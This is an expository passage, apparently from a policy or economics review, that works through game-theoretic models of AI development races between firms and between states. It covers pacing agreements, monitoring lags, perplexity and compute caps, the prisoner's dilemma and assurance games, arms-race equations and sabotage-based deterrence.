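Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a leader at capability 0.20, exactly on the safety threshold, and a follower at 0.10. If the leader paces at 0.5 and the follower races at 1, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays level because the gain of 2 × 0.5 from its own progress offsets the loss of 1 from its rival's. Discounted to today, this profit is worth 0.150, and one unit of value at catch-up is worth 0.549.

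| What happens after the follower catches up | Leader's value |
|---|---|
| Both firms pace | 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.400 = 0.370 |
| Both firms race | 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.345 = 0.340 |
| The leader never slows down, and both race throughout | 0.345 |

Slowing down benefits the leader only if the follower joins. If the follower does not, the leader loses only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make it race. Slowing down alone also adds very little safety, because the danger returns as soon as the follower passes the threshold. If the firms start exactly level, a slowdown by one firm does not reduce the danger even briefly, because its rival continues to advance the frontier.

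A joint slowdown can also come too late. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above safety, and two equally advanced firms are already above it. While they pause, their profits don't grow, but the danger remains. Pausing is better than racing only if they are less than about 0.06 above safety, which limits the pause to about 0.12 time units, or 3.6 years if a unit is 30 years. If they are further above safety, both firms prefer to keep racing.

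### The threat behind pacing

The simplest strategy that sustains pacing is a grim trigger. Each firm paces as long as both have always done so, and races forever once either departs from the agreed speed. A firm that cheats at a hazard of 0.9 gives up a pacing value of 0.4 for a racing value of 0.345. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that will always race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that, for more general profit functions, if the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)a, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to racing at every point along the path.

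Firms can also pace without remembering who cheated, as in the capacity races where two firms stop building early. Under Fudenberg and Koh's Markov strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so if either firm breaks away, the other races after it. The leader decides whether to wait. If the firms can remember the past and are patient enough, with r plus the hazard rate below a, they can take turns at risky development and both earn more than by staying at the safe speed.

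All of this assumes that cheating is visible at once. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption by adding a monitoring lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capability earns profit, creates danger or becomes visible to the rival. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because both firms then race at the same maximum speed.

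With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 above safety, a cheater that the rival never detected would get 1/2.4, or 0.417, which is more than the 0.4 from pacing. A cheater detected immediately would get 0.345. With a lag of L, its value is a weighted average of the two:

0.417 × (1 − w) + 0.345 × w, where w = e^(−2.4L)

Cheating and pacing are equally attractive at w = 0.23, so the longest tolerable lag is 0.61 units. The next table repeats the calculation at lower hazard rates.

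| Hazard rate above safety | Longest lag, model units | Longest lag if a unit is 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5.9 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 years |

These lags are long because, in 30-year units, even a firm at full speed raises its log profit by less than 7 percent a year. AI firms may gain much more from getting ahead. Suppose that a year at full speed adds 1 to a firm's log profit and subtracts 0.95 from its rival's, with a discount rate of 10 percent and safety still advancing at half of full speed. Firms can then sustain pacing with a lag of up to 1.6 years if the hazard rate is 10 percent a year, and up to about seven and a half months if it is 5 percent. Secrecy is a greater problem when the danger is lower, because firms have less reason to restrain themselves.

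The firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)a. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), they cannot sustain it however transparent they are. Monitoring matters only between these thresholds. A shorter lag can hurt in *Racing to Ruin*, but it always helps in this model because the firms have no doubts about each other's rationality and gain nothing by waiting for confirmation.

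### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation based on this idea: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, so the proposal resembles pacing at speed g more than the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin*.

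Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants to have much the same access as employees, could shorten the monitoring lag, L, by reporting a hidden acceleration while a system is still internal. L would then fall from the time between development and release to the time the report takes. Fudenberg and Koh make the same point about METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. But if only one firm admits them, its rival learns more about that firm and can still cheat unseen.

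In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes the related proposal that developers adopt common limits on capability and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This corresponds to waiting at the safety threshold until it moves. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in an essay on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In the model, such a pause is worthwhile only if rivals respond to it, which they can do only if they can see it. Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier.

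The enforcement these proposals need depends on how large the firms perceive the effective hazard to be. In the middle range, a public standard and a trustworthy monitor might be enough, because each firm wants to pace if it expects the other to. Below the lower cutoff, a firm would break the agreement even if it were certain its rival would find out and race in response, so only a penalty would hold it back. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Until then, a slowdown has to depend mainly on the firms' own incentives.

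### What would count as slowing down

Firms in the model can measure each other's capability exactly, at least after deployment, but real developers have no agreed scale for it. Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a score that falls as an AI model gets better at predicting text, and published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can learn from them. The company's pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began solving open problems in mathematics.

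Kaplan welcomes the disclosure but objects to basing a limit on loss. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so the numbers are not comparable. A cap would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan, quoted in The Rupture Brief, says may be "a more dangerous path". Three OpenAI models show how much capability this later stage of training can add. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

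Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when perplexity is held constant, the capability of open-weight reasoning models rises 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a firm that obeyed a perplexity cap would still advance at about 0.52. Safety advances at only 0.5 in Fudenberg and Koh's example, so the cap would not quite stop the frontier from pulling away from safety. Companies that shifted their effort to reinforcement learning could go faster still. A rival watching only perplexity might never notice, and in the earlier example with a hazard of 0.9, undetected racing yields a higher payoff than pacing.

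Kaplan's remaining concern is that companies would spend the delay finding better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly object in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could stockpile such methods and then advance suddenly if it broke the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's firms cannot do this because their speed never exceeds 1. If one firm could jump ahead by J before the race resumed, its value from cheating in the same example would be 0.345 × e^(2J), even with immediate detection. That exceeds 0.4 once J is above 0.074, which is a little over two years of full-speed progress when one unit of time is 30 years. If the rival had stored equal progress and used it at once, this threshold for J would double.

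Larsen and colleagues also point out that a company could manipulate perplexity. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would spot this trick, but they would need to inspect training methods and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, since it would slow some progress and other measures could follow.

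Auditors could instead track how companies use their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular audited disclosures and a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent, and more compute goes to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. Such disclosures would show a rival's effort before it produced a stronger model, which could shorten the monitoring lag. But they would miss gains in compute efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason. Using both measures would leave companies fewer ways to speed up undetected, though both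 could still miss progress in reinforcement learning that takes little extra compute.

### If the firms disagree, or a third one races

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If one firm instead believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3, the optimistic firm values racing at 1/2.3, or 0.435, and therefore stops pacing. The more worried firm cannot prevent this by threatening to race, because the optimistic firm already expects a race and prefers it. An agreement thus depends on the less worried firm, and evidence of danger helps sustain it only if it persuades that firm. Pachocki's public warnings may matter for this reason. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

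The model also treats safety progress as free and independent of what the firms do. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing in the example is possible only if g is at least 0.1. If safety advances more slowly than that, the safe speed is too low to be worth keeping to. If the firms had to pay for safety research, each would be tempted to leave it to the other, since the threshold protects both. A slowdown could free compute and staff for safety work and so raise g. But if researchers needed stronger AI models to make progress on safety, slowing capability would slow safety as well.

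The restriction to two firms is probably the most serious limitation. The argument about visible stopping in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of rational firms that can all see one another. Pacing is more fragile, because the danger to everyone depends on the most advanced system. If two firms paced while an equally capable third raced, the hazard would be the same as if all three raced, and the two that paced would lose profit. In the middle range, both would do better to race too. An agreement therefore has to include every developer that could reach the frontier. Some of those developers are in China, which is why Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

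## Two states choosing between a race and a halt

If American companies slowed down on their own, Chinese ones could overtake them, so much of the debate about a slowdown concerns the two governments. Several models of the governments' choice include both a large advantage for the state that develops advanced AI first and a catastrophe that would hurt both states. Yet in one model the states race even though each expects racing to leave it worse off, and in another each may halt out of self-interest.

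### When acceleration pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one with fewer precautions. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, both lose c, which represents all the shared dangers of hurried development.

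Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c anyway, so joining in costs nothing extra. If the rival is at baseline, accelerating brings the cost c on both. Acceleration is therefore the best choice in every case if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 20.

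| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff if c = 10 | Own payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

The RAND model produces the dilemma in its title for only some values of c. When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, they are in an assurance game, and a country should stay at baseline if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

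Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and neither strategy earns more in the meantime. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, any c above 2 can keep both at baseline, whereas c must exceed 20 in the one-off game. Accelerating first helps a country only if AGI arrives in that round, but it makes the rest of the race dangerous. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, c has to exceed 10, so countries that think AGI is close are harder to restrain.

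Capability does not accumulate in this version. A country that accelerates for one round has no lead in the next, so its rival can restore parity just by accelerating too. Cheating would be more tempting if cheaters kept their lead, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model with a monitoring lag.

### How a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts later, when both states are already racing and have only to decide when to deploy. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The payoffs are

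Leader: (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × πV − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state compares them. Leading is better than following if

V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

But leading has a positive expected value only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

The table uses illustrative values of 10 for I, 0.8 for π and zero for S, so the winner takes everything.

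| Cost of catastrophe, D | Leading beats following if V exceeds | Leading has positive expected value if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If D is 100 and V is 30, for instance, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20. A state that expects its rival to deploy would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects a loss. A worse catastrophe widens the range in which the state deploys at a loss and does not discourage it from deploying. V can fluctuate randomly over time and π rises with time spent on safety research, but neither changes the comparison at the moment of deployment.

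For contrast, Tan applies the same reasoning to a nuclear first strike. When S is zero, the threshold for striking is the formula in the last column of the table, so a larger D does deter. The two cases differ only in what happens when a state waits. Waiting preserves the peace in the nuclear standoff, but in the AI race the rival deploys anyway, so the danger is there whether or not the state waits.

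The result therefore depends on what each state expects its rival to do. Suppose V is 30 and neither state will ever deploy unless the other does. Waiting is then worth 0 to each and deploying is worth −6, so both waiting is an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. This equilibrium breaks down if the states expect V to keep rising. Once V passes 37.5, deploying alone is profitable, so each state expects the other to do it. Each then prefers to deploy slightly earlier, since a small loss is better than the −20 from following. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date until V is only 12.5, when leading is also worth −20 and going first no longer has an advantage.

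Tan disputes the common expectation that a limited AI disaster would make states more cautious, because a disaster that raised their estimate of D from 100 to 200 would leave the first threshold at 12.5. But a disaster could also change how likely they think a catastrophe is. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 20, so even in this model a limited disaster could delay deployment somewhat.

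A warning could also make a state hurry if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, because D then no longer cancels out. Suppose D is 100 and the state puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Letting the rival go first adds 10 to the expected damage, which equals the cost of deploying, so the state would be willing to deploy a system worth nothing. If both states think this way, each has more reason to race the larger it believes D to be.

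A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. Tan finds that this penalty should be 2D, because each of the two states loses D in a catastrophe. In the example with D at 100, a penalty of 200 raises the first threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which the states' combined expected payoff is zero. Guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of V would have the same effect.

Nobody could collect the money after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that the leader post it in advance and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, even if nothing goes wrong. Because the forfeit is certain, it acts like a higher cost of deployment, and 40 would be enough in the example instead of 200. But no state could post the sum required for a catastrophe that ended civilisation, and Tan considers liability most effective for severe but survivable disasters. The scheme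 also requires an authority that can take money from the United States or China, which is harder to imagine than one that can fine a company.

### When a halt is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states deciding how to pursue superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all fields. Each state can race, accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and take every precaution. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states.

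The chance of winning follows the logistic contest success function, with the lead divided by σ, which measures uncertainty about the technology. Racing adds the skipped precautions, 0.15, to a state's capability. If two states are level and σ is 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. With W at 1, the payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
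|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

If C is 1, a catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better than losing. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, so a moratorium is not an equilibrium. If C is 3, a state that races alone gets 0.33, compared with 0.50 if both pause, so neither would leave a moratorium if it expected the other to stay. It is also an equilibrium for both to race, and a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause. If C is 10, a state does best by pausing even if its rival races.

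The boundaries between these outcomes are at about 1.6 and 8.9. Both are lower when there is less to win or when luck matters more. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the first boundary to 0.8, and doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect.

Under a moratorium in this model, one of the two states still gets superintelligence, though safely, and the other still loses. The baseline strategy in the RAND model also ends with one country developing AGI. Both models therefore compare a reckless race with a careful one in which a state still has reason to fear losing.

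### Whether one more racer adds danger

In the RAND model, the shared cost, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In Tan's model, a state that holds back does nothing to reduce the risk. In both models, the shared harm therefore cancels out when a state compares its options against a racing rival, and racing is the best reply. Abraham and colleagues still find a cooperative equilibrium because they allow for a rival that has not accelerated.

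In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses while its rival races lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 12.3 percent, because that state is careful and sometimes still wins. But its chance of winning safely falls from 42.5 to 18 percent, so pausing alone is worthwhile only for a state that regards catastrophe as extremely bad.

Suppose instead that each racing state has an independent 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whether or not it wins. With the other values unchanged, a state would prefer to pause against a pausing rival once C exceeded 1.3, and against a racing rival once C exceeded 1.6. The states would therefore face an assurance game only in the narrow range between those values. Above it, each would pause without needing to trust the other. This version fits a race in which the loser finishes its system soon after the winner, but not one in which the first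 superintelligence prevents all others, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assumes.

A state's decision to race may provoke its rival to race, even if a second racer adds no danger directly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no rival is certain to race no matter what, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race.

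In the example with C at 3, a state that believes its rival has a 30 percent chance of pausing, whatever the state itself does, should race, because the expected payoff is 0.08 from racing and 0.02 from pausing. If the state's own pause would raise that chance to 60 percent, the expected payoff from pausing rises to 0.23, and the state should pause. With C at 1, racing is still better even if the state has the same influence, with an expected payoff of 0.36 against 0.32 for pausing. The argument for pausing to influence the rival also requires the rival to see the state's choice before responding, which is impossible if they move simultaneously.

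The United States' influence depends partly on whether China is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could start a race by accelerating its own development in order to win.

### How bad it is to lose

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* formalises the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's payoff depends only on its own and its rival's capability. The paper justifies this by treating domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as a future one. Because the payoff leaves out catastrophe, no level of catastrophic risk could make a state in this model stop racing.

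At the other extreme, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* treats a halt as a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. The game is then an assurance game once racing alone has a negative expected value, which happens when the probability of catastrophe exceeds

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

The threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 percent, because a state that secretly builds superintelligence and controls it has already won.

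The formula leaves out the cost of losing because neither state can lose while both have halted. Fear of losing still makes racing the best reply to a rival that races, but it gives a state no reason to break a halt that the other is keeping. In the RAND model and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, however, the states keep racing carefully during the halt, so cheating reduces a state's chance of losing. A permanent ban could therefore be easier to sustain than a promise to proceed carefully, if both states believe the ban is permanent. If they expect someone to build superintelligence eventually, they again have reason to fear losing.

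Who wins the race also matters less if nobody can control the resulting system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that it would be about as bad for China to develop superintelligence first as for the United States to, because the system would probably be misaligned either way. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, if a race between evenly matched states carried a 50 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, a moratorium would be an equilibrium even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing.

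Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race. They also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because they doubt that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, since rivals might steal the system or remain only slightly behind.

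Racing alone is then exactly as good as mutual restraint, and racing still beats restraint against a rival that races. A state that saw any chance of its rival racing would therefore race. Mutual restraint is a firm equilibrium only if racing alone is strictly worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which could make racing alone worse, but they leave this out of their numbers.

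### Whether the leader keeps its lead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that the capability gap stays the same while both states pause. A leader would have more to lose from a halt if its rival could use the time to catch up. Suppose the gap is 0.2, C is 2, and W and σ are 1 and 0.1 as before. The leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, compared with an expected payoff of 0.53 if it races alone. It prefers to pause even if the follower races. But the follower has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and an expected payoff of 0.21 if it races, so it breaks the moratorium.

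If the halt lasted long enough for the follower to catch up, the follower would keep to it because it would then have an even chance of winning. The leader would break it, because an even chance is worth 0.50 to the leader and racing alone is worth 0.53. Both states would accept a halt that closed only part of the gap and left the leader with a 53 to 79 percent chance of winning. How much of the gap closes could depend on the wording of the agreement. A ban on going beyond today's frontier would let the follower catch up to it, while a freeze on all development would preserve the gap, except for what the follower could copy.

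If only the leading state halts, it loses its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. It also estimates that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next closest developer reached the frontier. Both countries would then have to choose between resuming development and being overtaken, as a leader that halts alone would.

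### When the states see different dangers

In all three main models, the two states have the same estimate of the harm a catastrophe would do. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation and stress that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks. Suppose that, in their model with the values used above, one country believes c is 30 and the other believes it is 10. The less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried one then has to accelerate too, so their average estimate of 20 doesn't affect the outcome.

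Two countries may race even if both are worried. If both believe that c is 30, each stays at baseline only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Both therefore accelerate if each sees more than a one in three chance that the other isn't worried.

States can keep to a moratorium without believing that the risk from racing is especially high. In the example from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with level states and C at 3, both have to put that risk at about 10 percent or more. A government that put it at 2 percent and expected the same gain in speed would keep to a moratorium only if C were above 18.

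*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments are becoming more worried, citing the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the safety institutes founded since. It also cites surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the model, however, researchers' estimates matter only if the two governments adopt them, and the evidence that they have is mixed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, while Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

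Rendall and colleagues point out that states are also likely to disagree about who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the leader would keep to a halt that preserved its lead but not to one that left the states level. If both governments thought they were slightly behind, each might believe that a freeze would guarantee its own defeat.

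Even a shared estimate might not lead to a halt, because the people who decide have payoffs of their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the example of an American governing party that has to win an election every four years and may put short-term results ahead of the country's long-term interest. Katja Grace wrote in a 2023 essay for TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. If such people shape national policy, the government may race even when a halt would be better for the country as a whole.

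## Arms build-ups, sabotage and verified limits between states

A state that fears losing an AI race can build up in step with its rival, attack before the rival becomes too strong, sabotage the rival's project, or agree to limits and inspections. Scholars had modelled most of these options for weapons long before anyone applied the models to AI.

### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars, the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with two equations. If x and y are the two states' stocks of arms,

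x′ = k × y − a × x + g

y′ = j × x − b × y + h

The reaction rates k and j measure how much each state adds per year for every unit its rival holds. The restraint rates a and b measure how much each state slows its build-up for every unit it holds itself, because of the burden of those arms. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would make a state arm even against a disarmed rival.

To see when the race settles down, suppose the second state permanently adds one unit. The first state's stock then rises until restraint balances the extra reaction, which happens after a rise of k/a. The second state responds to that rise by adding (j/b) × (k/a). If this is less than the original unit, each round of responses is smaller than the one before, and the stocks converge. The race is therefore stable if

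j × k < a × b

This condition has the same form as Sytsma's condition for a closing gap. The table shows two cases in which both grievances are 10.

| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction rates, k and j | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Restraint rates, a and b | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| j × k against a × b | 0.04 < 0.09 | 0.12 > 0.09 |
| Second state's response to its own extra unit | 0.44 | 1.33 |
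| Long-run result | Stocks settle at 140 and 80 | Stocks eventually double about every 15 years |

The first state reacts strongly in both cases, so whether the race grows without limit depends on how strongly the second state reacts. If the stocks were AI chips and the only restraint were that a sixth of them wore out each year, the race would grow without limit once each state bought more than one chip a year for every six its rival held.

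Richardson saw the equations as a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think. The states in his model have no goals and no foresight. They react at the same rate whether arming is cheap or ruinously expensive, and they never consider using the weapons. Explaining why a state would stop arming at a particular level, or attack, requires a model in which states make choices.

### Arming to deter an attack

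*Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell, 1993) models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between arms and consumption and decide whether to attack. Arms have no value in themselves, but a state with too few gives the other a reason to attack. Powell finds conditions under which neither state ever attacks, and identifies a peaceful Markov perfect equilibrium that both states prefer to any other peaceful equilibrium.

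A simple example shows when arms deter an attack. Suppose two states each have 10 units a year, spend 3 on arms and consume the other 7. The winner of a war would consume 16 a year from then on and no longer need arms, while the loser would consume nothing. War also costs each state the equivalent of 3 a year. If a state's chance of winning is its share of total arms, an evenly matched state expects 0.5 × 16 − 3 = 5 a year from attacking, which is less than the 7 it consumes in peace. It would attack only if its chance of winning were above 62.5 percent.

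*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) reaches a much less peaceful result. In its model, states choose arms simultaneously in each period, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to fight. In the example, a state whose rival spends 3 could cut its own spending to just above 1.8 without provoking an attack, so both spending 3 is not an equilibrium. But if both cut their spending to 1 and consumed 9, a state that spent 7 for a single year and attacked would win with probability 87.5 percent and expect 11 a year afterwards. That gain is worth the extra 6 it spent unless it discounts the future very heavily.

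No single level of arms is safe from both temptations, so the states randomise. Jackson and Morelli prove that when the cost of war is moderate, every equilibrium includes three kinds of arms level. Doves are the most lightly armed and never attack, though they are sometimes attacked. Hawks are the most heavily armed, and they sometimes attack but are never attacked. Deterrents fall in between, with more arms than they would need against a weakly armed rival but enough to discourage a hawk. There is some chance of war in each period, though peace can last a long time first. If arms become more effective at winning wars, wars become less frequent, because the states more often choose levels that offset each other.

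An earlier version of the paper, Jackson and Morelli (2007), attributes the difference from Powell to timing. Powell's states take turns, so each must arm knowing that its rival will respond before it can adjust. This removes the chance to economise for a year or to arm suddenly and strike. Data centres resemble Powell's arms because a rival can watch the construction and respond before it is finished. Better training methods are closer to the arms in Jackson and Morelli's model, because a developer can introduce them before a rival can respond.

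Jackson and Morelli also let states sometimes negotiate a binding settlement after arming. A better chance of settlement makes peace more likely overall, but it also widens the differences in arms levels and makes war more likely when negotiation fails. States may be worse off because they arm more heavily to improve their bargaining positions.

### Attacking before power shifts

In these models each state can rearm as much as its rival. A state is more tempted to attack when it expects to become permanently weaker. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, summarise the usual argument that a leader may attack a follower that is catching up because the follower cannot credibly promise not to use its future power.

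Suppose two states are dividing resources worth 100, of which 20 arrive before the balance of power shifts and 80 after it. Each state loses 10 if they fight, and the winner takes everything that remains. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning now but a 30 percent chance after the shift.

The declining state expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most all of the 20 available before the shift. After the shift, its rival could get 0.7 × 80 − 10 = 46 by fighting and will not accept less, which leaves the declining state at most 34 of the 80. The declining state attacks because peace would give it at most 54 in total.

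War leaves the rival with only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so both states would prefer a peaceful split of 65 for the declining state and 35 for the rival. But the rival would have to accept 35 or less after the shift, when it could get 46 by fighting. If the shift were smaller and left the declining state with at least a 37.5 percent chance of winning, the rival could offer enough to keep the peace.

The state that attacks need not be the leader. Bonfatti and O'Rourke point out that Japan attacked the West in 1941 although it was the one catching up, and they explain this by its dependence on strategic imports. A country that relied on foreign chips and expected to lose access to them could be similarly tempted to attack. In an AI race, the follower may also be the state whose relative power is declining, if the leader is about to build a system that would make it overwhelmingly powerful.

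### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage is a less damaging form of preventive attack than war. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project behind it. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear strike because the other would strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, meaning that a state would disable a threatening project before it was finished.

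Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

Delaney gives a probability of about 70 percent to the premise that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it. Automated AI research could turn a small American lead into military dominance, and a system that escaped American control would threaten China as well. But even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before some were launched, and China might expect to stay close behind the United States.

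*China would then sabotage American projects.* The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and covert damage to power lines and cooling, and escalate to missile strikes. Delaney counts the premise as true only if the attacks delay American development by at least six months, and gives it a probability of about 60 percent. China has reason to distrust any American promise of restraint, just as the declining state in the example distrusts its rival. But it would also fear retaliation, and it may never see a clear moment to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM has no red line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, the red line in nuclear deterrence.

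Delaney again gives a probability of about 60 percent that the United States would back down, reasoning that American voters care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominance. The United States might instead harden its data centres, spread training across many sites or dismiss the threat as a bluff. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

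Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 percent chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. Delaney presents the figures as personal judgements and treats the premises as largely independent. The premises may not be independent, since China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to back down.

### What the threat has to achieve

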